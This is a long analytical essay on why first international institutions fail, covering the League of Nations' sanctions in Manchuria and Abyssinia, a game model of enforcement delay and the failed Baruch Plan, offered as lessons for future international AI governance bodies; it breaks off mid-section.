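# Why first-generation international institutions fail, and what that implies for early AI bodies

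## What is a first-generation institution, and when has one failed?

An international organisation is a body that at least three states create by treaty or charter, with regular meetings and a permanent office. Governments have set up more than 500 of them since 1815, for purposes including delivering post across borders, setting labour standards and preventing war. The first organisation to take on a new problem often struggles. The League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War founded in 1920 to keep the peace, did not prevent a second world war, and its members dissolved it in 1946. Several ambitious organisations planned in the 1940s never opened an office. Governments are now building the first international bodies for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and the record of earlier organisations bears on what they can expect.

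A first-generation institution is the first international body, or serious plan for one, to take on a given problem. Plans count because a first attempt can fail before the body is set up. First-generation institutions do not always fail. The International Telegraph Union of 1865 and the Universal Postal Union of 1874 both still operate, though the Telegraph Union has changed its name.

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, define an international organisation as a body with at least three member states, a full meeting of members at least once every ten years, and a secretariat (the permanent staff who work for the body itself) with an address. A body that no longer meets all three criteria counts as having ended. Researchers can easily apply this test to hundreds of cases, but it leaves out much real cooperation. Roger and Rowan (2021), in *Analyzing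 international organizations*, assembled data on 260 informal organisations and re-ran several important studies with them. Some results changed, which suggests that findings about treaty-based bodies do not automatically hold for looser ones. This matters for AI because much of the cooperation so far takes the form of summits and networks of national offices.

### Five outcomes

An organisation has died when it stops work and has no successor. The Warsaw Treaty Organization, the Soviet-led military alliance, is a clear case because its members dissolved it in 1991 and did not replace it.

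Replacement occurs when a newly founded body takes over the work. The Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, which administered American aid after the Second World War, became the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 1961. The new body kept the Paris headquarters and most of the members, added the United States and adapted the mandate. Integration occurs when an existing body takes over the work. The Schengen Agreement, under which several European states gave up border checks between them, began outside the European institutions, and the European Union absorbed it in 1999.

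Debre and Dijkstra call all three outcomes "failure". The word is partly a technical term from survival analysis for the moment when a case leaves the data. They also justify it by arguing that the original treaties no longer allowed these bodies to move forward. The word is a strain for Schengen, because its rules went on to cover many more countries than the five original signatories. Dijkstra et al. (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, count 200 terminated organisations out of 534 and ask the more useful question of whether their end left a gap or their work continued elsewhere.

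The fourth outcome is a zombie organisation, which still meets and spends money but makes no real progress on its task. It is easy to miss because nothing formally ends. The political scientist Julia Gray, who introduced the category, placed nearly 38 per cent of a sample of economic organisations in it in *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018). One of her examples is the Arab Maghreb Union, an economic grouping of North African states. It went dormant four months after its founding because of an uprising in Algeria. Meetings resumed and continued until 1994, when Libya refused to take its turn in the presidency. A summit in 2001 collapsed after the Moroccan foreign minister stayed away, and the members did not meet in full again until 2012. On a strict reading of the ten-year test, the union would have counted as dead from 2004, eight years before it revived.

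Finally, a plan may never take effect. In October 1924 the League's Assembly adopted the Geneva Protocol, which would have tied disarmament to compulsory arbitration of disputes. Britain rejected it, and it never came into force (1914-1918-online, *League of Nations*, 2019). Statistical studies of survival track organisations only from when they open, so they miss cases like this one and understate how often first attempts fail.

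### Lasting and working

An institution has failed, in the ordinary sense, if it did not do what its founders set it up to do, even if it still exists. A body can pass the survival test with just an office and one full meeting a decade. Gray sets a higher standard for a living organisation, at least one meeting a year and some progress on its mandate, but she finds that even those that meet it vary widely in how much they achieve.

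A body can also do poorly at its original task and well at a different one. West African governments founded the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) in 1975 to integrate their economies, but it did little to free trade. In 1990 it turned to security and intervened in the civil war in Liberia. Gray reports that many observers now regard its peacekeeping arrangements as the most effective in Africa. If its members had closed it in 1989 for lack of results, they could not have used it a year later. A more recent policy brief, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray 2026), argues that stagnation is not necessarily failure, because a body that keeps meeting preserves its legal authority and institutional memory until politics change. But this argument could be used to excuse almost any idle organisation, and nobody can tell in advance which ones will become useful.

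The opposite case is a body that ends because it has finished its task. The peace settlement of 1919 placed the Saar, a coal-mining territory between France and Germany, under League administration for fifteen years, after which its inhabitants would vote on its future. The League held the vote in 1935, a clear majority chose Germany, and the League's Council returned the territory. Handing it to Hitler's government did little for peace, but the League had carried out the task as the treaty defined it, so the end of its administration should not count as a failure.

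### The League of Nations in outline

Most arguments about first-generation institutions depend on the case of the League of Nations. Its founding charter, the Covenant, formed the first part of the Treaty of Versailles, the 1919 peace treaty with Germany. The preamble, reproduced in UN Geneva's *Covenant of the League of Nations*, sets two aims: "to promote international co-operation and to achieve international peace and security". The Covenant came into force on 10 January 1920, and UN Geneva records that 41 member states attended the first Assembly that November. In total, 62 states belonged to the League at some point.

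It had three main organs:

- The Assembly brought together all members, with one vote each. It admitted new members by a two-thirds majority and could discuss anything that affected the peace of the world.
- The Council was smaller and dealt with disputes between states. The founders planned permanent seats for five great powers and four seats for elected members. The United States never joined, so the Council opened with four of each; by 1938 it had three permanent members and eleven others.
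- The Secretariat, under a Secretary-General, prepared the meetings and ran daily business. Its officials came from more than 30 countries and answered to the League, not to their own governments.

On most matters of substance, the Assembly and the Council could act only if every member present agreed. Procedural questions needed a simple majority.

Several other bodies grew up around these organs. The Permanent Court of International Justice heard legal disputes between states, and the International Labour Organisation (ILO) drew up standards for working conditions. Technical agencies dealt with health, economics and finance, and transport. A Permanent Mandates Commission reviewed how the Allied powers governed the "mandates", the territories that Germany and the Ottoman Empire had lost in the war.

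Mumby (2022), a history from the League's archives, notes that by 1942–43 it was clear the League would not revive after the war. The Allies had decided to build a new organisation. The last Assembly sat in Geneva from 8 to 18 April 1946, and 35 of the 46 remaining members voted to dissolve the League. According to the United Nations' *Predecessor*, the League handed its assets to the UN and ceased to exist from 20 April. By Debre and Dijkstra's definitions, this looks more like replacement than death.

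### Did the League fail?

For a long time hardly anyone questioned that the League had failed. It existed to prevent another great war, and one broke out in 1939. Its record on smaller conflicts was also weak. According to 1914-1918-online, the Council received 24 disputes between 1921 and 1936. It resolved five, all between small or medium-sized countries, and left six unresolved. The source's count does not classify the other thirteen. The disarmament conference that opened in 1932 broke down after Germany walked out. Tsagourias (2020), in *The League of Nations and Visions of World Order*, lists the usual explanations: defective design, too few resources, no enforcement power, and members who did not honour their commitments.

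Since the end of the Cold War, a number of historians have argued that this verdict covers only half of what the League did. Ruth Henig, writing in History Today's *The League of Nations*, rejects the view that it was a "complete failure". She points out that the Permanent Court had heard 66 cases by 1939 and that the UN reproduced it almost unchanged as the International Court of Justice. The ILO still operates, and the UN copied the Secretariat's structure and working methods. Susan Pedersen, the historian most closely associated with the revival of interest in the League, made a similar case in an interview with Shenk for *Dissent*'s *Booked* series. She described the League as an incubator, with the World Health Organization growing out of its health agency and UNESCO out of its committee on intellectual cooperation. Tsagourias notes that the specialised agencies, which outlived the League,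 accounted for more than half of its spending in the late 1930s.

Pedersen told Shenk that the League could not succeed at its main job because it was too partial, too closely tied to the victors and the imperial order, and too badly damaged by the American decision to stay out. Her most original claim is that the mandate system, which was meant to steady the empires, ended up as a way to challenge them. The Allied powers accepted international oversight of the mandated territories to make their rule there look legitimate. But when people in Syria, South West Africa and Western Samoa rose against that rule, the League had to investigate, and its inquiries publicized their grievances around the world.

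Maiolo and Robson (2025) argue in *The League of Nations* that the League's overriding purpose was to secure control of the world's resources, weapons and populations for its leading powers, among which they include the United States. Officials presented questions about labour, migration, debt and raw materials as technical matters for experts, which kept those questions away from the people most affected. The United States influenced the League without formally joining it, partly through private foundations that gave League organisations $5.5 million to $6.5 million. Maiolo and Robson reject both the old verdict and the newer one, writing that the League, judged by this purpose, was "very far from a failure".

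Both sides of the argument about the mandates rely on much the same facts. Maiolo and Robson reply to Pedersen that petitions to Geneva tended to vanish, and that offering a hearing with no prospect of a result took the force out of peaceful protest. Her research gives them some support. In Western Samoa, 90 per cent of the men signed petitions for self-government, but the Mandates Commission condemned the movement's leader, Olaf Nelson, and the New Zealand administration banished him. Publicity of this kind may have weakened imperial rule in the long run, but it did little for the Samoans who asked for help at the time. It is also hard to say how much the League contributed to the end of empire, because the Second World War followed so closely.

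Maiolo and Robson's larger thesis is useful because it addresses whom the League worked for, which other accounts sometimes overlook. It is less convincing as a claim that the League succeeded. They describe an order meant to stop Germany, Italy and Japan from mounting a successful challenge, and all three mounted one in the 1930s. They concede that the League defended an unstable hierarchy, and fall back on the point that many of its principles survived after 1945. That is a claim about the League's legacy, much like Henig's, but with the opposite moral judgment.

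The Covenant's two aims, keeping the peace and promoting cooperation, are a fairer standard for judging the League than any purpose historians infer afterwards. The League failed to keep the peace, which was the main reason for creating it. It did a fair amount to promote cooperation, and much of that work lasted, though the benefits were shared unevenly.

### Weak design or unwilling states?

Three causes recur in explanations of why first attempts fail. The first is an enforcement gap, the difference between what a body's rules require and what anyone will do when a member breaks them. The League used its economic sanctions only once, and without effect. The second is the absence or exit of a great power, meaning a state that can defeat the body's purpose by itself. The League suffered from both. The third is membership design, the rules on who may join, when, on what conditions and with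 what votes. The League's membership design kept Germany out until 1926.

Many people at the time blamed the League's member governments rather than errors in drafting the Covenant. At the final Assembly the French delegate Joseph Paul-Boncour quoted another speaker's view that the League had not failed: "It was the Governments which abandoned it." (The words are often attributed to him, but the text in *Last Session of the League, 8-18 April, 1946* has him quoting them.) The Spectator (1946) agreed in its issue of 26 April, holding that the League had the powers it needed if only its members had applied them. Delegates had an interest in defending the Covenant they had worked under, since a sound Covenant strengthened the case for a new organisation on similar lines, but their point is still a serious one. The unanimity rule looks like a design flaw because it let a single Council member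 block action, but governments wrote it because they did not want other states to outvote them. A stricter Covenant might have had fewer signatures.

This problem affects all the evidence on international institutions. Weak design may cause failure, or an unwillingness to cooperate may cause both the weak design and the failure. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge the problem in their own statistics: organisations may be strong because major powers invest in them, and such organisations would probably last longer anyway. They decline to choose between the two explanations. The difference matters to anyone designing an AI body, because better rules will help if weak design causes failure, but may only produce a treaty that the great powers refuse to sign if the cause is what those powers want.

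Comparing institutions can narrow the question but not settle it. Gray finds that organisations with similar designs and similar members differ widely in how active they are, so design and membership cannot fully explain the difference. She attributes much of it to the quality and independence of the staff. The League's health and economic agencies worked under the same Covenant and for largely the same governments as its Council, yet their work carried on into the UN while the Council's peacekeeping collapsed. However, their tasks required far less of those governments, since sharing disease statistics did not mean risking war with Japan or Italy.

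## Why could the League of Nations not enforce its own rules?

The League's hardest task was stopping a member that had gone to war. Its main tool was Article 16 of the Covenant, which required every member to cut all trade and financial ties with the offender at once. Members imposed these sanctions only once, against Italy in 1935–36, and only in part, and Italy still won its war. Enforcement was weak partly because of the Covenant's wording. Governments weakened it further in 1921, and in the 1930s they were unwilling to do much of what the text still allowed.

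### What Article 16 required

Article 16 applied only when a member went to war "in disregard of its covenants under Articles 12, 13 or 15". Under those articles, as published by UN Geneva, members agreed to take any serious dispute to arbitration, a court or the Council, and to wait three months after the ruling or report before fighting. They also agreed not to attack a member that complied with a ruling, or with a Council report supported by everyone except the parties to the dispute. If the Council could not agree on a report, members kept the right to take whatever action they thought necessary. In that case, a state could wait out the delay and then go to war without triggering Article 16. Members also promised in Article 10 to respect one another's territory, but breaking that promise did not by itself trigger Article 16.

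A breach had five consequences:

- The offender automatically counted as having committed an act of war against all other members.
- Members had to end all trade and financial relations with it "immediately", ban dealings between their nationals and its nationals, and prevent its nationals from dealing with those of any other state, including non-members. It is hard to see how they could have done the last of these without a naval blockade.
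- The Council had a duty to recommend what armed forces each member should contribute, but members had no duty to follow the recommendation.
- Members had to help one another with the resulting losses and let co-operating troops cross their territory.
- The Council could expel the offender if all its other members agreed.

The economic measures were therefore compulsory and the military ones voluntary.

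### Who decided that a breach had occurred

The Covenant's drafters made the consequences of an illegal war automatic, but they did not settle who would judge that a war had begun and that it broke the Covenant. *Economic Sanctions and International Security*, a law review article from the mid-1920s, follows the argument through the League's records. Edvard Beneš of Czechoslovakia held that only the Council could find a breach and order members to act. The Dutch delegate, supported by Britain and by Lord Robert Cecil, one of the drafters, wanted each state to judge for itself. Small states had a particular reason to want some freedom because, as the Swedish government pointed out, a great power under blockade might occupy a smaller neighbour to protect its own supplies.

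The Assembly settled the matter on 4 October 1921 with nineteen resolutions, which *Economic Sanctions* (1935), a newspaper article, reprints in full. The fourth left each member to judge for itself whether another had broken the Covenant, but added that members would violate the treaty if they neglected their duties under Article 16. The obligation was still binding, but a government could avoid it by deciding that no breach had occurred.

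Other resolutions loosened the timetable. The Council would recommend a plan for joint action and a starting date for sanctions, but the Assembly rejected a proposal that it should "fix" the date. Pressure could increase in stages, some states could delay, and members should cut off a civilian population's food only if other measures were clearly inadequate. These changes were sensible, since a total and instant boycott would have hurt some members far more than others. But a potential aggressor could now expect a negotiation about sanctions instead of the immediate break the Covenant required.

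The Assembly meant the resolutions as provisional guidance until members ratified formal amendments. Under one amendment, the Council would have given an opinion on whether a breach had occurred, without counting the votes of the states at war. The amendments to Article 16 were still awaiting ratification long afterwards, according to the notes in *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, so the provisional guidance became the rule.

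Leaving the decision to each state prevented an offender from vetoing sanctions against itself, although it looks like a design flaw. White, in *The League of Nations, autonomy and collective security*, describes an argument that circulated before the sanctions of 1935. It held that the Council would have to decide unanimously, so a great power on the Council could block any action against itself. Jurists of the time rejected this because the Covenant placed the duty to impose sanctions directly on each member, so no Council decision was needed.

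The threat of Article 16 also had some early success. When Yugoslav troops crossed into Albania in 1921, the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, asked for a Council meeting to agree on measures under the article, and the crisis ended before members imposed any. In 1923 the Council's president warned Lithuania that it would face Article 16 if it kept violating its armistice with Poland. Later that year Italy seized the island of Corfu during a dispute with Greece. But the Allied powers settled it through their own conference of ambassadors, and the Council never had to decide whether to act against a great power.

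### Manchuria: a verdict without sanctions

The Japanese army began to seize Manchuria, in north-eastern China, on 18 September 1931. China appealed to the League three days later under Article 11, a general provision on threats to peace that carried no sanctions. In January 1932 it also invoked Article 15, which required a formal report. The Council sent a commission of inquiry under the Earl of Lytton to the region, and the Assembly adopted a report based on its conclusions on 24 February 1933. The Covenant allowed six months for the report, but the process took nearly thirteen from the appeal under Article 15.

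The verdict was clear. According to the Office of the Historian, only Japan voted against the report, and its vote did not count because it was a party to the dispute. Members also agreed not to recognise Manchukuo, the state Japan had set up in the territory, and appointed a committee to follow events. Japan responded by giving notice that it would leave the League.

The Assembly went no further than its report, which did not find that Japan had "resorted to war", the condition for sanctions under Article 16. Neither Japan nor China had declared war, but this was a convenient reading of a military occupation that had lasted well over a year. Under the 1921 resolutions, any member could have reached a different conclusion and cut off its trade with Japan, but none did. With the United States outside the League and most economies in depression, a boycott would have been expensive and easy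 to evade, and no government wanted to risk a naval war in the Pacific to enforce it.

### Abyssinia: sanctions without the decisive measures

The League moved much faster when Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. The Council gave a committee of six members 48 hours to report. On 7 October every Council member except Italy agreed that Italy had gone to war in breach of the Covenant. White notes that the Assembly's president explained that "no organ of the League has the power to decide" the question for all members, so each government stated its own view. Austria, Hungary and Albania dissented, citing their special position in relation to Italy, but most of the others agreed. A committee representing 52 states then drew up sanctions, which came into force on 18 November, about six and a half weeks after the invasion.

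They consisted mainly of four proposals. The figures for the first three come from *Nations and Sanctions*, a newspaper report on the position at 31 October:

- An embargo on arms for Italy, which 50 states accepted.
- A ban on loans and credit to the Italian government and to Italian public bodies and companies, which 47 accepted.
- A ban on imports from Italy and its colonies, apart from gold and silver, which 46 accepted.
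- A ban on exporting certain war materials to Italy, limited to goods that came mainly from League members.

Under the first measure in the 1935 sanctions against Italy, League members that already restricted arms sales to Ethiopia had to lift those restrictions at once, according to the official text reproduced in the Irish Statute Book. *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*, a working paper in economic history by Ristuccia, incorrectly describes the measure as an arms ban on both sides.

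The sanctions hurt Italy's trade, which had roughly halved by April 1936, according to League Secretariat figures in the newspaper report *Effects of Sanctions*. Britain gave up the most trade. Its monthly exports to Italy fell from about 1.84 million gold dollars in February 1935 to 82,100 in early 1936. Part of this drop was in coal, although coal was not on the embargo list. The Evening Post's *Effect of Sanctions* (1936) reports that Britain shipped 19,098 tons of coal to Italy in December 1935, down from 420,373 tons a year earlier.

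The effect on Italy's reserves is harder to measure. In July 1936 the chairman of the sanctions committee cited an estimate that Italy had lost half its gold, as *End of Sanctions* reported at the time. But a third of the reserve had already gone four weeks before the sanctions began, presumably largely because Italy was paying for a war. TWL Ethiopia's *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia* puts the Bank of Italy's gold at 5.8 billion lire at the end of 1934 and 3.9 billion by 20 October 1935. The government then stopped publishing the figures, so later estimates are uncertain.

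Even on a generous reading, the sanctions worked too slowly. *Collective failure* (Strang, 2024) estimates that the boycott of Italian goods would have needed about a year to exhaust Italy's foreign currency and force it to give up its campaign in Ethiopia. The Italian army took Addis Ababa, the Ethiopian capital, on 5 May 1936, less than six months after the sanctions started.

#### Oil and the Suez Canal

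The most important omissions from the sanctions were oil, coal, iron and steel. On 2 November 1935 the sanctions committee discussed adding them, but it put off the decision and dropped the idea in January 1936. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, proposed oil sanctions again on 2 March, but opponents in the British and French cabinets blocked him.

Doubts about an oil embargo against Italy had some technical basis. A League committee of experts found in February 1936 that an embargo would need three to three and a half months to take effect, even if every exporter joined. If only League members took part, oil would only become more expensive and harder for Italy to buy. An embargo could succeed only if the United States limited its exports to their pre-1935 level. The United States produced two-thirds of the world's oil, and Strang reports that its shipments to Italy rose fivefold.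 President Roosevelt had no legal power to stop them, and the Senate refused to grant it, according to The Nation's *Do Sanctions Work?*.

Ristuccia tested the argument by estimating Italy's monthly demand for crude oil from 1930–35 data and modelling an embargo. The result depended almost entirely on what the United States counted as normal peacetime supply. If it had sent about 11,400 tonnes a month, its highest monthly figure before the war, Italy could have kept its factories running by raising the price of oil at home. If it had sent only the peacetime average of about 2,000 tonnes, industrial output would have fallen by 80 per cent. The published version, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2006), is more favourable to an embargo, concluding in its abstract that Italy was vulnerable if the ban included oil residuals, the heavy products left over from refining.

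Mussolini reportedly told Hitler in 1938 that wider sanctions of this kind would have forced him out of Ethiopia within a week. The remark comes from the memoirs of Hitler's interpreter and is hard to reconcile with the experts' figure of three months. Even if sanctions had damaged Italian industry, they might not have saved Ethiopia. Ristuccia points out that Italy had been moving troops and equipment to East Africa since January 1935, and thinks it already had enough there to win regardless of any non-military action others took.

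Closing the Suez Canal could have worked faster. Bunk's *Beyond / Comparison* describes an army of nearly 390,000 troops in Italy's East African colonies, supplied by ships through the canal. But Italy might well have treated a closure as an act of war. Strang finds that British leaders wanted above all to avoid fighting Italy. They accepted sanctions largely because voters demanded them before the 1935 election. The French government wanted to keep Italy as a partner against Germany. The measures both governments chose offended Mussolini but were too weak to stop him.

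#### Why members lifted the sanctions

By the summer of 1936 the sanctions could no longer achieve their purpose. Ethiopia's armies had lost and its emperor had fled. Germany had also sent troops into the Rhineland, a border region it was required to keep demilitarised, and Britain and France now worried more about Hitler. On 4 July the Assembly voted 44 to 1 for the resolution that led to the end of sanctions on 15 July. According to *Assembly Adjourns*, only Ethiopia voted against and four states abstained.

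The failure then weakened the rule. White reports that by 1937 a majority in the Assembly had come to treat sanctions as optional. Members did later use one other part of Article 16, when the Council expelled the Soviet Union in December 1939, two weeks after it attacked Finland. Expulsion burdened the other members less than any other penalty in the article.

### Inspectors in Germany: detection without an adequate response

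The armies in Manchuria and Ethiopia were in plain view, so the League's failure there was not due to undetected violations, which sometimes keep governments from enforcing an agreement. Violations of arms limits are easier to hide, and the disarmament of Germany after 1919 shows how much verification can achieve by itself.

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, military aircraft and poison gas. To enforce these terms, the Allies sent inspectors, the Inter-Allied Military Control Commission, who answered to the victorious governments rather than the League. The commission worked in Germany from 1920 to early 1927 and supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of guns and millions of rifles, but German officers and officials obstructed it, hid weapons and kept forbidden staff and training arrangements going.

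The inspectors found many of these violations. After a general inspection in the autumn of 1924, the Allies refused to leave the Cologne area in January 1925, when the treaty had scheduled their withdrawal. They lifted this penalty a year later, after the Locarno agreements had improved relations with Germany, even though Germany had not fully complied. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* exposed secret military co-operation between Germany and the Soviet Union. That month the Allied governments agreed to end the inspections.

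Responsibility then passed to the League's Council, which could order investigations in Germany by majority vote but never did. In March 1935 Hitler announced that he was rebuilding the army, so no investigation was needed to prove the breach. The Council condemned it a month later and asked a committee to consider what economic measures members might use if a state did the same in future.

Britain wanted a stable and prosperous Germany, and France had learned from occupying the Ruhr in 1923 how expensive it was to enforce the treaty largely alone. Better inspection would have changed neither. Inspection shortens only the time between a violation and its discovery, and in Germany most of the delay came after discovery.

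### How delay changes the incentive to comply

A simple model shows why that delay matters. In each round, two states choose whether to comply with an agreement or cheat. If both comply, each gets R per round. If one cheats, it gets T per round for the L rounds the other takes to respond. The other then stops complying for good, and each gets P per round from then on. T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. Each state gives the next round a weight of d relative to the present one, where d is between 0 and 1. A patient government has a d close to 1.

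A state that always complies gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − d) in total. A state that cheats gets T for L rounds and P in every round after that, which is worth [T(1 − d^L) + P·d^L]/(1 − d). Complying is at least as good as cheating when

d^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If the response comes after one round, a state complies as long as d is at least 0.5. If it comes after four rounds, d must be at least the fourth root of 0.5, about 0.84, so governments must be much more patient to comply with the same agreement.

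An agreement that requires more of its members usually offers them larger gains but also makes cheating more tempting. Suppose R rises to 4 and T to 9, while P stays at 1. The right-hand side becomes 5/8, and with a delay of four rounds d must be about 0.89. A weak penalty has a similar effect. The last row of the table uses the first agreement's values but raises P to 2.5, so a cheat loses little when the others finally respond.

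| Agreement | Minimum d, L = 1 | Minimum d, L = 4 | Minimum d, L = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1) | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Deeper (T = 9, R = 4, P = 1) | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Shallow, weak penalty (T = 5, R = 3, P = 2.5) | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

In Manchuria, L had no limit. If no response ever comes, d^L shrinks towards zero and no degree of patience makes compliance worthwhile. In Germany, the inspectors kept the first part of L short, but their governments let the rest last for years. In Ethiopia, L was short by diplomatic standards, but the penalty was so mild that P was close to, and perhaps above, what Italy would have had by complying.

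The model leaves out two things that worked against the League. In the model, punishing a cheat does not hurt the state that does it, but Britain lost nearly all its exports to Italy by imposing sanctions over a war in which it had little direct stake. Each member was better off leaving sanctions to the others. A cheat in the model also stops gaining once the others respond, but an invader keeps the country it has conquered unless somebody is prepared to remove its army. A late response to conquest is therefore worth much less than a late response to, say, a broken tariff agreement.

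### Enforcement or management?

Scholars disagree about how much treaties need penalties. *On Compliance*, by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes (1993), argues that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign, since they negotiated them and chose to join. It attributes most breaches to ambiguous wording, a lack of money or administrative capacity, or the time countries need to adjust. Because sanctions are costly, rare, and of little use when a government cannot comply, it recommends managing compliance through clear reporting, help with resources, and a process for settling what the rules mean.

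George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They accepted that compliance is often high and enforcement often weak, but objected that many treaties require little more than their members would have done anyway. They called an agreement deep if it requires states to act very differently from how they would without it. States are more tempted to cheat on deep agreements, so these agreements need stronger penalties. High compliance with shallow treaties is therefore a poor guide to whether states would comply with deep ones.

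The League's failures over peace and security fit the second account better. Japan and Italy understood their obligations and had the capacity to meet them. The League also tried most of the managerial remedies. It investigated, published its findings, offered conciliation and gave both governments many months to change course. Ambiguity played a part in Manchuria, where the words "resort to war" gave a way out to members who already wanted one. Chayes and Chayes could fairly answer that they were describing ordinary treaties, and that aggression by a great power is an extreme case. Much of the League's work on health and transport was ordinary in this sense, and it managed without sanctions.

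Their disagreement is partly about which treaties to count. An agreement to exchange information can probably rely on management. A treaty that requires a state to give up something it badly wants, such as territory or a military advantage, is in the deeper row of the table, and good reporting will not make states comply with it if nobody acts on the reports.

### Would members have used stronger powers?

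A stronger Article 16 would not necessarily have made the League succeed. Governments had several chances to create one and took none of them. At the Paris peace conference, France argued for an international army, but Britain and the United States refused. In 1921 the Assembly could have given the Council the power to decide whether a breach had occurred, but it chose to leave that decision to each state. The Geneva Protocol of 1924 would have had the Council call on its signatories to apply sanctions immediately against an aggressor, but it never came into force.

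Members also left existing powers unused. The Council could already recommend military action against Italy, and governments could have banned oil exports without amending the Covenant. White reads the legal writing of the period as supporting what delegates argued at the final Assembly, that the League had enough authority but its members lacked the will to use it. This argument is persuasive for 1935, because a Council with binding powers would still have included Britain and France, whose cabinets would have had the same reasons to avoid a war with Italy.

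Rules can still affect what governments are willing to do, particularly by making delay harder. The 1921 resolutions urged members to pass the necessary laws in advance. If members had also agreed in advance on a list of banned goods that included oil, Britain and France would have had to argue publicly for an exemption instead of just postponing a decision. That might have gained some weeks, but it would not have secured American co-operation. Ristuccia believes Britain and France could have won that co-operation if they had wanted it, but calls this a personal opinion open to debate.

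The cases of Yugoslavia in 1921 and Italy in 1935 are the best indication that the wording of Article 16 mattered less than members' willingness to act on it. The article's compulsory trade sanctions were the same in both cases. Yugoslavia was small and Britain was ready to act against it, so the threat was enough. Against Italy, the most important members feared what would happen if sanctions worked.

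## Why did the most ambitious postwar plans never take effect?

After 1945 governments tried to build stronger institutions than the League, and two of their plans would have required more than most states had ever accepted. One would have given an international authority ownership of the world's dangerous nuclear plants. The other would have put tariffs, cartels, commodity prices and employment policy under a single trade organisation. Neither body ever began work. A much weaker nuclear agency opened in 1957 and still operates, and a "provisional" trade agreement of 1947 lasted until 1995. These outcomes only partly support starting modestly, because the two ambitious plans failed for different reasons and, of the two weaker arrangements, only the trade agreement did the main job of the body originally planned.

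### Ownership instead of inspection

On 24 January 1946 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution, which set up the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission was to propose ways of limiting atomic energy to peaceful uses and removing atomic weapons from national arsenals. Its twelve members were Canada and the states on the Security Council. It could only make proposals, which under the UN General Assembly's *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised* went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

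Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, led the work on an American proposal. Their consultants included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. The consultants started from a weakness in inspection. Power stations and bombs use the same materials and much of the same equipment, so inspectors would have to judge the intentions behind every national programme while governments competed to get ahead. They concluded in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, that this rivalry made inspection "unworkable as a sole means of control".

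The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed in March 1946 to take the dangerous nuclear work away from governments. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could still operate research reactors and power stations, with fuel and licences from the Authority. Inspection would be much easier, because any dangerous plant outside the Authority's control would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have warning and plants of their own.

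Part of the scheme depended on "denaturing" reactor fuel. The consultants thought the Authority could mix in another form of the same element, which would make the fuel useless for bombs unless someone carried out a difficult separation. Other scientists soon attacked the idea, and it has not worked out. Without it, safe activities were much harder to distinguish from dangerous ones, and the Authority would have had to control far more of the civilian industry.

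President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. He kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies, and he added penalties, whereas the original report had relied mainly on early warning. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he asked for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators and said that no veto should protect them. He warned that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate.

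Baruch wanted to avoid the kind of delay that had weakened the League. Acheson and others thought the fight over the veto was a distraction. If a great power broke the treaty, the only serious sanction would be the threat of war, and in practice a UN vote would neither authorise nor prevent it.

### The Soviet reply and the Commission's votes

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days later by proposing a much simpler treaty. States would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and, within three months, destroy existing ones, which only the United States had. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would handle scientific exchange and compliance, and the veto would remain.

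The Soviet position on enforcement soon shifted, at least on paper. In July Gromyko told a committee that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators, though he also called the American emphasis on inspection greatly exaggerated, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, reports that in October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the delegation, warned Moscow that it looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved a proposal for special inspection bodies within the Security Council system. In June 1947 Soviet delegates proposed regular inspection of nationally owned plants, but the Commission's majority held that inspection without international ownership was not enough.

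The UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted its first report, built around Baruch's proposals, on 30 December 1946. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and a newspaper account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* gives the vote as ten to none. (Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but the Council did not vote on approving the plan until 1948.) A US government history, OSTI's *international control*, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947, but the Commission kept meeting until May 1948, when its *Third Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* declared an impasse.

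By then the United States was using the process mainly to win an argument. In a telegram of June 1948, the State Department told its UN delegation to use the Council debate to draw the world's attention to the Soviet refusal. The telegram set out in detail what to do after a Soviet veto, but if the Soviet delegate unexpectedly voted yes, the Council should adjourn while the delegation waited for instructions. On 22 June nine members voted for the resolution to approve the plan, but the Soviet Union vetoed it, and Ukraine also voted against. The General Assembly endorsed the majority plan later that year but could not make anyone carry it out.

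The Assembly dissolved the Commission on 11 January 1952 and gave its work to a new Disarmament Commission, as Security Council Report's *A/RES/502 (VI)* records. The old Commission had produced three reports in six years but no treaty.

### Who had to give up what first

The United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to eliminate atomic weapons under some kind of international control. They disagreed about the order of the steps, which would determine who was left vulnerable if the agreement collapsed halfway.

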